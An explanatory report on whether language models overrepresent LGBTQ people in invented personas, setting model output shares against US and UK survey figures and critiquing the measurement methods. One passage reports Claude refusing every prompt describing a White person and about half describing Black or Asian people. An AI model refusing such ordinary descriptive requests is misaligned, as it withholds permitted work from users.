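# Overrepresentation of LGBTQ people in text by language models: comparison with population statistics and whether it is bias

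## What does it mean to say that a language model overrepresents LGBTQ people?

Language models, which power programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, overrepresent LGBTQ people when the share of lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or queer people among those they invent exceeds the share that surveys find in the population. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) tested four models by having them describe people and state each person's sexual orientation. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made the person gay, lesbian, bisexual or otherwise non-heterosexual in about nine of every ten descriptions that started from a common American first name, while surveys put the LGBTQ share of US adults near one in ten. Results vary widely with the prompt, and some models write almost no same-sex couples in love stories. The models in these experiments date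 from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may produce different shares.

### How a model produces a profile

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. To write a profile, or persona (a description of an invented person, often ending with a list of attributes), the program picks a word or fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities. It repeats this process, called sampling, until it picks a marker for the end of the text. Because the picks are random, the same prompt can produce a different person on each run. A researcher can run the prompt a few hundred times and count how many of these people are women, Catholic, or gay.

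Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, pictures text generation as a tree. Each branch is a possible next fragment, and each complete path is a text the model could write. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities along it. The true share of texts with a gay character under a given prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that contain one. Nobody can add up every path, so researchers estimate the sum from a sample. Rios-Sialer drew about 200 very short love stories about a nurse from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and had three other models judge whether each couple was same-sex. With the plain prompt, the same-sex score was zero. In a sample of that size, a zero is still consistent with a true share of up to about 1.5 percent.

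Two settings of the random draw affect the count. The first, temperature, widens or narrows the gaps between probabilities. If a model gives two possible answers 60 and 40 percent at temperature 1, it gives them about 64 and 36 percent at temperature 0.7. The second, top-p, discards unlikely words. At 0.9, the program keeps only the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least 90 percent. Wang, Brignac and colleagues used 0.7 and 0.9. If a model put 92 percent on "heterosexual" at the line for orientation, close to what surveys would suggest, it would print "heterosexual" every time under those settings. Because the settings make the most likely answer even more likely, they can also make a model that strongly leans toward "bisexual" print it almost every time.

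Shares of this kind are fairly stable from one batch to the next. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe a matching person, with eight attributes that included sexual orientation. They repeated this ten times with the same 826 sets of answers. In the populations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share that the researchers classed as LGBTQ+ averaged 29.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The figure is therefore a repeatable property of the model and prompt together, since the probabilities of a model's outputs depend on the prompt.

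The runs also have to be separate. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers and sent each request in a separate context, so that earlier profiles could not influence later ones. A user who asks for twenty people in one message may well get a more varied set of people than from twenty separate requests, because the earlier characters are in the model's context when it generates the later ones.

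The probabilities come mostly from training on very large collections of text. Developers then usually add preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model towards answers that human or automated raters prefer. Either stage can raise or lower any group's share of the people in the model's text.

### Sexual orientation and gender identity

Sexual orientation is about the sex or gender of the people someone is attracted to, and surveys usually record it as an identity such as heterosexual, gay, lesbian or bisexual. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, or neither. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex recorded at their birth, and they may have any sexual orientation, including heterosexual. "LGBTQ" covers both orientation and gender identity, while "sexual minority" covers only orientation.

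Studies of language models often conflate sexual orientation and gender identity. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) criticize most work on gender bias in language technology for conflating gender with sex and leaving out sexual identities. Wang, Brignac and colleagues offered their models three answers for orientation (heterosexual, homosexual and bisexual) and grouped the last two as "LGBTQ", but the prompt gave the models no way to mark a person as transgender. Their "LGBTQ" figures therefore cover only sexual minorities. Comparing them with a survey total that includes transgender people is slightly inaccurate, because that total counts some heterosexual transgender people whom the models' answers could not identify.

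Amidei and colleagues recorded gender and orientation in separate fields, with "non-binary" (neither exclusively a man nor a woman) as a gender and "LGBTQ+" as an orientation. For GPT-4o, the non-binary share was 29.2 percent and the LGBTQ+ share 29.9 percent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet both were 3.22 percent, and for GPT-3.5 both were 0.14 percent. Totals this close suggest that the models mostly gave both labels to the same invented people, though totals alone cannot prove it. If so, GPT-4o's 30 percent includes few gay men or lesbians, and it is not closely comparable to the nine in ten from GPT-4o-mini, who are all gay or bisexual men and women.

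### Overrepresentation as a ratio

A count means little until there is something to compare it with. The reference distribution is the set of population figures that a researcher chooses for the comparison, such as the share of US adults who identify as LGBTQ. A model overrepresents a group, relative to that reference, when the group's share in the outputs is the larger of the two. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, express the comparison as a representation ratio:

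R = p / p*

In the ratio p / p*, p is the group's share in the model's texts and p* is its share in the reference distribution. If 30 of 100 profiles describe a sexual minority and 10 percent of people belong to one, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.10 = 3. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio below 1 means underrepresentation. In the same example, heterosexual people have a ratio of 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78.

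The ratio cannot exceed 1 / p*, so it can reach at most 10 for a group that makes up a tenth of the population and at most 4 for a group that makes up a quarter. The same surplus in percentage points produces a larger ratio for a smaller group, which is one reason to report the difference (here 20 points) next to the ratio. Small samples also make the ratio uncertain. With 30 hits in 100 profiles, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 40 percent for the model's true share, and from about 2.2 to 4 for the ratio.

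A larger source of disagreement is the choice of p*. The invented people in Amidei and colleagues' main populations were on average 28 to 32 years old, depending on the model, and younger adults identify as LGBTQ more often than older ones. If the right figure for that age group were 20 percent instead of 10, the ratio in the example would drop from 3 to 1.5 without any change in the model's output. The right figure also depends on the country. Van der Linden and colleagues wrote "in the United States" into their prompt, which makes American labor statistics a natural reference, but a request to describe "Juan" names no country, so it has no equally obvious reference.

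Van der Linden and colleagues use "overrepresentation" more narrowly, to mean that a model raises a group above its real share across occupations generally. When a model makes already lopsided occupations more lopsided, they call it "stereotype exaggeration." They studied only race and gender, but the same distinction applies to sexual orientation. A model could portray people as gay more often in all occupations, or do so mainly for hairdressers. They treat their labor statistics as a descriptive baseline, not an ideal, and Wang, Brignac and colleagues treat their own reference figures the same way. A ratio of 3 shows that there is a gap, but it takes a further argument to show that the gap is unfair or harmful.

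### Three things a study may count

A text can mention a person's sexual orientation because the prompt requires it. Wang, Brignac and colleagues asked for a 200-word description that covered sexual orientation, followed by a list in which the model had to choose from a fixed set of answers. Amidei and colleagues also required an orientation, but they let the model word the answer and sorted the wordings into categories afterwards. With either method, every profile includes an answer unless the model refuses the request, so the share of each orientation is easy to calculate. These shares measure how a model fills in a detail that many ordinary descriptions of a person would leave out.

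A model may also mention an orientation that nobody asked for. The profiles in van der Linden and colleagues' audit had fields for name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography, but none for orientation. A profile could therefore show that a man was gay only if the model mentioned, for example, a husband or a coming-out story in his biography. It is hard to choose a denominator for counting such mentions, because writers seldom say that a character is heterosexual. Imagine 100 biographies of which four mention that the person is gay, one mentions that the person is straight, and 95 mention neither. The sexual-minority share is 4 percent of all the biographies and 80 percent of those that state an orientation. Neither figure is directly comparable with a survey in which nearly everyone answered a question about their orientation.

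A third method infers orientation from the relationships in stories. Shieh and colleagues asked five models from 2023 for stories of at most 100 words, some of them about two American romantic partners. They identified each partner's gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "husband", then classified the pair. Non-heterosexual pairs appeared in fewer than 3 percent of the stories, with median representation ratios between 0.04 (two non-binary partners) and 0.28 (two women). This method captures what a reader would see, but it classifies couples rather than individuals. It counts a bisexual woman with a boyfriend as part of a heterosexual pair, and it counts a pair with one non-binary partner as non-heterosexual whatever the two would call themselves. The comparable population statistic is the share of couples who are same-sex, not the share of people who identify as gay or bisexual.

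So the same model could produce a ratio far above 1 for required answers and a ratio far below 1 for couples in stories.

### Where the shares matter

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) notes that researchers and companies have begun to use models in place of people in opinion surveys and user studies, and criticizes the practice. Simulated samples, like samples of people, need to be representative. Suppose that 80 percent of sexual minorities and 50 percent of everyone else support some policy. Support would be 53 percent in a population with 10 percent sexual minorities, but 77 percent in a simulated population with 90 percent. This error arises only if the researcher lets the model choose the participants' orientation. Many simulations fix the demographic make-up in advance, so the model's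 default share doesn't affect the results, but what the model writes for each group can still distort them. *Unequal Voices* (2025) reports that models write identifiably different text for queer and non-queer contexts.

Product designers use personas to picture their customers. Van der Linden and colleagues mention design research and product development among current uses of generated data, and they argue that the people a model depicts shape how an organization imagines its users. A team that asks a model for six personas will probably not compare them with census data.

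Generated text also becomes training material. Wang, Brignac and colleagues note that developers often train new models on knowledge from older ones, and warn that the skew they measured could grow in later releases. They did not train a model to test this conjecture.

The case for matching the population is weaker in fiction. Readers don't expect the cast of one novel to mirror the country, and a writer may or may not want a gay lead. The case is stronger for the combined output of a few models when very many people use them to write stories, and Ostrow and Lopez observe that creative writing is a widely advertised use. The share of characters who belong to a group also doesn't show what roles they play. In a 2025 conference abstract on their story experiment, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude cast characters named "Juan" as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once.

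The last use involves real people. Chat systems can remember earlier conversations, and a user's name or habits may lead a model to infer things the user never mentioned. Wang, Brignac and colleagues present their name-based prompts, such as "Write a 200 word description of Juan", partly as a way to study such guesses. But a model that describes an invented Juan as bisexual may not treat a real user named Juan as bisexual. If it did, the representation ratio would understate the problem, because the model can be wrong about individual users' orientations even when the shares across all users are correct.

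## What share of people are LGBTQ, by age and sex?

Recent national surveys estimate that 9 to 12 percent of American adults are LGBTQ. The lower figure comes from Gallup, which interviewed more than 13,000 adults by telephone in 2025. Its February 2026 release, *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.*, reports that 86 percent said they were heterosexual, 9 percent gave an LGBTQ identity and 5 percent did not answer. Bisexual people made up 5.3 percent of all adults, more than half of the LGBTQ group. Gallup's estimate of the LGBTQ share was 3.5 percent in 2012, the first year it asked, and roughly 7 percent between 2021 and 2023.

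The higher figure, 12 percent, comes from the Household Pulse Survey, an online questionnaire that the US Census Bureau ran. The Human Rights Campaign Foundation, which belongs to an LGBTQ advocacy organization, analyzed 2.45 million responses from July 2021 to September 2024. Reed (2026), in *Nearly 1/3 Of Young Adults Identify As LGBTQ+ According To New Report*, calls the result the highest figure from any major survey. According to the Foundation's *LGBTQ+ Adults in the United States*, about 65 percent of these LGBTQ adults are bisexual or use a related label, 30 percent are lesbian or gay, and 5 percent are transgender or "gender-expansive" people who identify as straight. A count of sexual minorities would exclude that last group and come to about 11.4 percent of adults.

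Estimates of the share of US adults who are transgender differ by a factor of almost three. The Williams Institute's *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?* (2025) puts it at 0.8 percent. The institute, a research center at the University of California, Los Angeles, combined federal health surveys from 2021 to 2023 with statistical modeling. Its estimate is 2.72 percent at ages 18 to 24, 0.42 percent at 35 to 64 and 0.26 percent at 65 and over. Gallup's numbers imply about 1.1 percent of adults. The Household Pulse analysis gives 2.34 percent, but for a category that also includes gender-expansive people. About a quarter of this group call themselves straight, so most also count as sexual minorities.

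### Age and sex

The share of adults who identify as LGBTQ falls steeply with age. In Gallup's 2025 interviews, 23 percent of adults under 30 identified as LGBTQ. According to WHMI, a Michigan radio station that reported on the same poll, the share was 10.4 percent at ages 30 to 49, 3.1 percent at 50 to 64, and 2.3 percent at 65 and over. The Household Pulse figures are higher but also fall with age, from nearly 32 percent at 18 to 24 to 22 percent at 25 to 34, about 12 percent at 35 to 44, and less than 8 percent in each older group.

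The table below shows LGBTQ identification by generation and sex. Most of its figures come from the previous year's release, Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification in U.S. Rises to 9.3%* (2025), which compared women and men specifically in the two youngest generations.

| Generation (birth years) | LGBTQ | Bisexual | LGBTQ, women | LGBTQ, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z adults (1997–2006) | 22.7% | about 13% | 31% | 12% |
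| Millennials (1981–1996) | 12.0% | about 6% | 18% | 9% |
| Generation X (1965–1980) | 4.8% | about 2% | – | – |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | about 2% | under 1% | – | – |
| Silent Generation (before 1946) | 1.8% | under 1% | – | – |
| All adults | 9.3% | 5.2% | 10% | 6% |

The totals for the three youngest generations are averages of 2023 and 2024 figures, and the baby boomer total is from 2023. The other totals and the split by sex are from 2024. Each generation's bisexual share is its LGBTQ share multiplied by the percentage of its LGBTQ members who are bisexual, both from Gallup. That percentage is 59 in Generation Z and falls to 19 among baby boomers. Most LGBTQ baby boomers identify as gay or lesbian.

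Bisexuality also accounts for most of the difference between the sexes. Young American women are two and a half times as likely as young men to identify as LGBTQ, and Gallup reports that most young LGBTQ women say they are bisexual. A realistic set of fictional Americans in their twenties would therefore include many bisexual women, far fewer gay men and even fewer lesbians.

LGBTQ identification has risen partly because younger people are replacing older ones, but it has also grown within generations. Gallup's average for millennials, who were all adults already, rose from 10.3 percent in 2020 through 2022 to 12.0 percent in 2023 and 2024. The average for baby boomers barely changed. Nobody knows yet whether today's youngest adults will keep their present labels as they grow older, and the polling company Ipsos (2024) raises this question about its own results. UK data suggest that many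 do. The share of people there aged 25 to 34 who identify as lesbian, gay or bisexual rose from 3.6 percent in 2019 to 6.4 percent in 2024, partly because many people who had been in the 16 to 24 group moved into this one.

Those British figures come from the Office for National Statistics' *Sexual orientation, UK* (2025), and they show that the large gap between young women and young men does not exist everywhere. Among British women aged 16 to 24, 6.7 percent identified as bisexual and 1.9 percent as gay or lesbian, a total of 8.6 percent. Among men of that age, 3.5 percent identified as bisexual and 3.9 percent as gay, a total of 7.4 percent. Across all ages, the total was higher for men (4.0 percent) than for women (3.4 percent). Ipsos found a similar pattern in 30 countries in 2023. Men were more likely than women to identify as gay (4 percent against 1 percent), and the two sexes were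 equally likely to identify as bisexual, according to NE Herald's *Survey finds about 9 percent of adults in 30 countries identify themselves*.

The expected share also varies with other traits that often appear in a profile. In Gallup's 2024 interviews, 21 percent of liberals identified as LGBTQ, compared with 8 percent of moderates and 3 percent of conservatives. The share was 11 percent in cities and 7 percent in rural areas. College graduates and other adults differed by one percentage point. The Household Pulse analysis found shares of 16 percent for Hispanic adults, 11 percent for White adults, 10 percent for Black adults and 9 percent for Asian adults. Gallup attributes the racial differences in its own data to age, since White Americans are older on average.

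### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys can measure identity (the label people give themselves), attraction (whom they desire) or behavior (whom they have had sex with), and the results differ a great deal. *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment* (Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, 2017) cites the National Survey of Family Growth, a US government survey in which adults aged 18 to 44 typed their answers into a computer. Eleven percent reported some same-sex attraction and 8.8 percent some same-sex sexual behavior, but only 3.7 percent identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual, about a third of the share who reported attraction.

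The share also depends on how many answers a survey offers. The National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent to Adult Health (Add Health) followed American schoolchildren into adulthood. *Prevalence of Sexual and Gender Minorities in a Swedish Adolescent Community Population* gives its results for 2008 and 2009, when 85.6 percent said they were totally heterosexual and 9.7 percent mostly heterosexual. Many people in the second group would presumably pick "heterosexual" if the only alternatives were "homosexual" and "bisexual". A language model that fills in a line for sexual orientation is supplying an identity label, so survey figures on identity are the closest match. Figures on attraction would be a better reference for a story about whom a character secretly desires.

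Even among surveys of identity, estimates depend on which answers are offered and counted. Gallup combines orientation and transgender identity in one question and accepts more than one answer. Ipsos also counts people who are asexual, pansexual, non-binary or gender-fluid. The British statisticians leave the 1.1 percent who chose "other" out of their lesbian, gay and bisexual total, because some of them may have misunderstood the terms or objected to being categorized. Estimates also depend on how non-answers are treated. Leaving out the 5 percent who gave Gallup no answer would raise its estimate from 9 to about 9.5 percent. If all of them were LGBTQ, the estimate would be 14 percent.

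People may also be less open with an interviewer than with a screen. Early results from the National Health Interview Survey, which the US government conducts through interviewers, put only 1.6 percent of people as gay or lesbian and 0.7 percent as bisexual (The Washington Times, 2014). The online Household Pulse Survey also found a higher LGBTQ share than Gallup's telephone poll, 12 percent compared with 9. The Human Rights Campaign Foundation attributed this gap to survey methods rather than a sudden change in how people identify (Ellerton, 2026, *12% of Americans Identify as Queer*). That is plausible, because the Household Pulse data are older. Gallup was finding about 7 percent for most of the period they cover, so the gap at that time was wider than 9 and 12 suggest. Interviewing by phone rather than online may not explain the whole gap, though, since the two surveys also differ in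 their questions and in who chose to respond.

Differences between countries are even larger. The Office for National Statistics estimates that 3.7 percent of UK adults are lesbian, gay or bisexual, but warns that low response rates have made recent estimates less certain. The 2023 Ipsos survey found an average of 9 percent across 30 countries, with 15 percent in Brazil, 10 percent in the United States and 4 percent in Peru, according to the news blog Joe.My.God. (2023). The age pattern also appears in international data. In 2024, Ipsos interviewed 18,515 people online in 26 countries and found that 17 percent of Generation Z, 11 percent of millennials, 6 percent of Generation X and 5 percent of baby boomers identified as LGBT+. These averages give each country equal weight regardless of population, so they do not describe the world as a whole.

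### Evidence that surveys count too few

Some people conceal their orientation even on an anonymous form. Researchers estimate how many with a list experiment, also called the item count technique. Participants read several statements and report only how many are true of them, never which ones. A randomly chosen group gets a short list of harmless statements, and everyone else gets the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I am not heterosexual." Because the groups are otherwise alike, the harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages, and the difference is the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true:

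share = average count on the long list − average count on the short list

If the short list averages 1.90 and the long list 2.10, the estimate is 20 percent. The researcher learns the share without learning any one person's answer, except when someone reports that none or all of the statements are true.

Coffman and colleagues extended this design by asking the short-list group the sensitive question directly after it had given its count, which let them compare direct and indirect answers from similar people. Reports of a non-heterosexual identity were 65 percent higher with the indirect method, and reports of same-sex sexual experience were 59 percent higher. Reports of same-sex attraction were only 9.4 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants were a large and varied group of internet users but not a representative sample, so the 65 percent figure is better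 evidence that people hide a non-heterosexual identity than of how many Americans hide one.

A newer experiment, Deal (2025), *Covariate-dependent Reporting Bias*, found a bigger gap. It surveyed 2,501 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Asked directly, 16 percent gave a non-heterosexual identity, while the list method put the share at 31 percent. The sample matched the population on age, sex and political affiliation, but its direct figure is well above Gallup's, so people on Prolific probably differ from other Americans in other ways. The 31 percent is also imprecise, because it includes the random variation in people's answers to the harmless items. If people's counts have a standard deviation of about one item, groups of this size give a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points.

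Careless answers also push the estimate toward one half. Deal's short list had four statements and the long list five. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, which gives an estimate that half of them are non-heterosexual. If a tenth of participants did this, a true share of 16 percent would show up as about 19 percent. More than four in ten would have to answer at random to raise it from 16 to 31 percent. That seems unlikely in Deal's survey, which admitted only people who had a good record in earlier studies and passed attention checks. Coffman and colleagues tested the method on eight statements that nobody has a reason to lie about, and found no significant difference between direct and veiled answers for seven of them.

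Results elsewhere are less consistent. *Can you repeat the question?*, an analysis of how respondents cope with sensitive questions, reports mixed evidence that list experiments yield more valid answers, and notes that counting events is extra work for respondents. In *Challenges for Measuring the LGBT Population and Homophobia in Mexico*, Gutiérrez found that estimates from the list method were not always higher than those from direct questions. Younger people were more likely to identify as non-heterosexual when asked directly, but this link disappeared under the list method. Older people may be more likely to hide their identity in direct answers, and the point estimates of Coffman and colleagues also tend in that direction. But random answers to the list questions would also flatten the age pattern, because they pull every age group toward the same figure. The Mexican result is a reason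 to doubt how steep the age gradient is, but it is not enough to show that there is no gradient.

### Evidence that surveys count too many

Surveys can also overcount minorities, because some people claim a minority identity as a joke or by mistake. Even a small share of heterosexual people doing this can matter, because they are a large majority. If 3 percent of the students in a school are gay and 2 percent of the rest say they are as a joke, a survey would find that about 5 percent are gay, and about two in five of those would be joking.

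Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, developed checks for teenagers who give extreme and possibly untruthful answers to many questions. The checks test whether students who report being gay also report an unlikely number of other rare things. In a 2012 youth survey, only 1 percent of teenagers with more moderate answers said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. Education Week (2014), drawing on an earlier estimate, reported that about 12 percent of teenagers may lie on surveys, but cautioned that the number who do it for mischief may be smaller. A later study of the same problem, summarized by Medical Xpress (2018), found stronger effects among boys than girls.

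A filter that removes jokers by their extreme answers can also remove some teenagers who really are gay, because they may report more drug use or suicide attempts than their classmates. Other researchers who looked for jokers in the Add Health data found that teenagers who reported same-sex attraction were no more likely than their classmates to be among them. Estimates of the size of the joker problem also depend heavily on the filter. *Adolescents with same-sex interest*, a Finnish school study, dropped students who complained about at least six of eight features of their school building and also said they brushed their teeth less than once a week. Those students reported same-sex interest more often than others, but in the younger sample they made up only 1.6 percent of boys and 0.4 percent of girls.

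None of these studies measured joke answers in surveys of adults. Telephone interviews leave less room for them than forms do, but false answers also occur outside classrooms and on other subjects. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, a guide to unreliable survey data, cites drug surveys from the 1970s in which 4 percent of respondents claimed to have used a drug that researchers had invented. If 1 percent of heterosexual adults ticked the wrong box in the Household Pulse Survey, they would account for about 0.9 of its 12 percentage points. An error of that size would barely change the share among people in their twenties. Among people over 65, where Gallup finds 2.3 percent, it could inflate the share by almost half.

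### A fair range for comparison

For US adults of all ages, 9 to 12 percent is a reasonable reference range for LGBTQ identity. The range for sexual minorities alone is about half a point lower at each end. List experiments justify also comparing against a higher figure. Raising Gallup's 9 percent by the 65 percent that Coffman and colleagues found gives about 15 percent, and raising it in proportion to Deal's result gives about 17 percent. Neither figure belongs in the main range, because both rest on unrepresentative samples and because the Household Pulse Survey, which is more private, may already count some people who would not tell a Gallup interviewer.

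The share of people who are LGBTQ depends more on age than on the choice of survey. For invented people around 30, like those in the study by Amidei and colleagues, the right reference is closer to 20 percent than 10, which is still far below the nine in ten that GPT-4o-mini produced.

A fair estimate of the share of young women in the United States who are LGBTQ is 30 to 40 percent. The lower end comes from Gallup's figure of 31 percent for Generation Z women, who were then 18 to 27. The upper end is a projection from the Household Pulse Survey, which implies a share of about 29 percent for women and men of those ages combined. If women exceed that average by as much as they do in Gallup's data, their share is about 40 percent. Most of these women would be bisexual.

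The LGBTQ share is most uncertain for older men. Gallup's 2.3 percent for people over 65 covers both sexes, but bisexual women, who account for most of the difference between the sexes, are rare at that age, so 2 to 3 percent is a reasonable starting estimate for men. Together, the Household Pulse figures imply a higher share, about 6 percent of adults aged 45 and over. Greater candor online or a small number of wrong clicks could explain this, and the published figures cannot distinguish between the two. A comparison for older men should therefore use 2 to 3 percent and report how the result changes at 6 percent. If a model made 12 percent of its older men gay or bisexual, its representation ratio would be 4 to 6 using the lower estimates and 2 using the higher one.

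## What did the main profile study do, and how large was the excess?

Wang and colleagues gave four language models common American first names and asked for a description of each person. The models described 82 to 97 percent of the people as gay, bisexual or otherwise non-heterosexual. Survey estimates reach about 40 percent at most, and only for young women. Some of the study's reference figures are wrong, which makes the excess look too large for men and women and too small for most generations, but most of the excess remains with better figures.

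Daniel Wang, Eli Brignac, Minjia Mao and Xiao Fang, of the University of Maryland and the University of Delaware, released the paper in August 2025 and later revised it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 70B from Meta and Command R+ from Cohere. They chose these models because all four reliably followed the format they needed, and because they were what the researchers described as each company's flagship in August 2024, although GPT-4o-mini was OpenAI's cheaper alternative to GPT-4o and Meta had a larger version of Llama 3.1.

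### The prompt and the answers

Every request used the same template, which required a 200-word description covering sexual orientation, occupation, socioeconomic status, religion, political affiliation and physical appearance. The model then had to repeat this information in a list headed "Attributes", with a single word or number after each colon. It could name any occupation, but for most of the other attributes it had to choose from a list in brackets. The options for sexual orientation were heterosexual, homosexual and bisexual, in that order.

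The model writes the description first, so it normally states the person's orientation there and then repeats it in the list. In one example from the paper, the description says that a young woman who makes online content supports the LGBTQ community and is heterosexual, and the list gives "Heterosexual". The researchers used keyword searches and manual review to check that the listed attributes appeared in the descriptions. However, the prompt included the options from the start, which the researchers acknowledge may have made some answers more likely.

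Models occasionally answered with a word not on the list. The researchers converted these answers to the nearest option, for example "lesbian" to "homosexual". Their combined "LGBTQ" category also includes a few answers that they filed under "other". Almost all of these came from Command R+, and they made up at most 1.4 percent of that model's answers in the two largest samples.

### Names and group labels

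An implicit prompt contained only a first name. For gender, the researchers used the US Social Security Administration's lists of the 100 most popular boys' names and the 100 most popular girls' names of the past century. They asked each model for five descriptions per name, which gave 500 men and 500 women per model. With so many names, the ethnic or class associations of any one name have little effect on the total.

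The samples for age and ethnicity were much smaller. Each group had ten names and 50 descriptions. A name stood for a generation if it was among the 200 most popular names for that generation and for no other. The ethnic names came from an analysis of New York City baby names from 2011 to 2016, which scored each name on an "ethnic neutrality index":

index = 1 − (P²White + P²Hispanic + P²Black + P²Asian)

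Each P is the share of babies with that name who belong to the group. A name that only Hispanic parents chose would score 0, and a name split equally among the four groups would score 0.75. The researchers used the lowest-scoring names.

An explicit prompt replaced the name with a phrase such as "a Hispanic man". The researchers collected 50 of these descriptions per group. In the age and ethnicity groups, half described men and half described women. The researchers planned to collect 2,100 texts from each model, 1,500 with names and 600 with labels.

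All requests ran at a temperature of 0.7, which probably raised the shares somewhat. In a single choice between two answers, one chosen 91 percent of the time at that temperature would be chosen about 84 percent of the time at temperature 1. But the setting can't explain the excess, because a model with realistic probabilities would have chosen "heterosexual" even more often at 0.7.

### The results

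The table shows the percentage of people each model wrote as gay, bisexual or otherwise non-heterosexual, according to the paper's appendix. Each cell is based on 500 texts in the name columns and 50 in the label columns.

| Model | Men's names | Women's names | Men, by label | Women, by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.2% | 70.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 89.4% | 82% | 100% |
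| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 95.8% | 98% | 100% |
| Command R+ | 81.4% | 89.8% | 26% | 62% |

When prompts gave only a name, heterosexual people were a small minority in seven of the eight samples. The exception was Claude's women, of whom 29 percent were heterosexual. When the prompt contained a label, 13 of Command R+'s 50 men (26 percent) were gay or bisexual, compared with about four in five of the men it described from names. That is still more than four times Gallup's current estimate for American men.

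The label results seem to include an accidental repeat of the experiment. The ethnicity tests had a "neutral" group, whose prompt presumably mentioned a man or a woman and no ethnicity. The sexual-minority shares in that group were 100 percent for Claude, 86 for GPT-4o-mini, 100 for Llama and 60 for Command R+. The averages of the shares for men and women in the table are 100, 91, 99 and 44 percent, in the same order. Only Command R+ differs much, and samples of this size can produce a 16-point gap by chance.

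The size of the excess varied by group. For example, all four models almost always answered "heterosexual" when the prompt called the person a Baby Boomer.

Only Claude refused any requests. It refused two of the 500 prompts with women's names, but it refused every prompt that labeled the person White and about half that labeled the person Black or Asian. The percentages in the appendix include refusals in the denominator, so the sexual-minority share for one of these groups can be low because Claude wrote few descriptions.

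### How the study measured the gap

The researchers used a binomial test to compare each share with a reference figure for the same group. The test gives the probability that random sampling would produce a result at least as unusual as the one observed if the model's true share equaled the reference share. A small probability is evidence that the two shares differ.

GPT-4o-mini made 465 of its 500 named men gay or bisexual. The reference share for men was about 3 percent, which corresponds to 15 out of 500, give or take about four. The probability of getting 465 by chance is effectively zero. The tables mark results with one, two or three asterisks when the probability is below 5, 1 or 0.1 percent.

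A statistically significant difference can still be small. In a sample of 500, a model with a true share of 6 percent would usually differ significantly from a reference of 3 percent. The revised paper therefore also reports a statistic for the precision of each share and another for the size of the gap.

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the model's true share. For GPT-4o-mini's named men, the 95 percent interval runs from 90.4 to 94.9 percent. The method is useful for shares close to 0 or 100 percent, where the simplest textbook formula is unreliable. If all 50 people in a sample are bisexual, that formula gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 92.9 to 100 percent.

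These intervals are calculated as if every text were independent, although there were five texts for each name. Counting each name once would widen the interval for GPT-4o-mini's men to about 86 to 97 percent, which is still far from any population figure.

The size of the gap is expressed as Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p) − 2 arcsin(√q)

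Here p is the model's share and q is the reference share. The arcsine converts each proportion into an angle in radians. This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where random variation is smaller, so a given h is about equally easy to detect at any point in the range. The value of h is 0 when the proportions are equal and about 3.14 when one is 0 percent and the other is 100 percent. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For GPT-4o-mini, h was 2.26 for men's names and 2.13 for women's.

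### What the deviation score leaves out

Wang and colleagues summarize each model's results in a deviation score, the fraction of tests that were significant. For sexual orientation, they tested both the heterosexual and the LGBTQ share in each of 12 groups, which gave 24 tests per model and prompt type.

With names, all four models scored 0.917, meaning that each deviated significantly from the reference figures in 22 of 24 tests. This was the highest possible score, because the other two tests concerned Generation Alpha (people born from 2013 on), for whom the researchers had no reference figure. The paper's discussion of sexual orientation gives every model a score of 1, which matches the tables in the first version of the paper but not those in the revised one.

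The score doesn't measure the size or direction of a gap. With the Baby Boomer label, Claude made none of its 50 people gay or bisexual, while the reference share was about 7 percent. This difference was just significant at the 5 percent level. It added as much to the score as the gap between 93 and 3 percent for GPT-4o-mini's named men, though it was much smaller and in the opposite direction. Command R+ and Claude also had similar scores with labels, 0.792 and 0.875, although Command R+ made 26 percent of labeled men gay or bisexual and Claude made all of them so.

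The two tests in each group also largely duplicate each other. If nearly everyone in a sample is bisexual, the heterosexual share has to be low, so one unusual result usually counts twice.

Claude's score with labels also includes two results that are not based on any answers. Claude refused all 50 prompts about White people, but the appendix reports shares of 0 percent heterosexual and 0 percent LGBTQ for this group and marks both as highly significant deviations. The score of 0.875 equals 21 out of 24, and the count reaches 21 only if it includes these two results. A refusal is not evidence about how a model distributes sexual orientations, though removing the two results would lower the score only slightly, to 19 out of 22, or 0.864.

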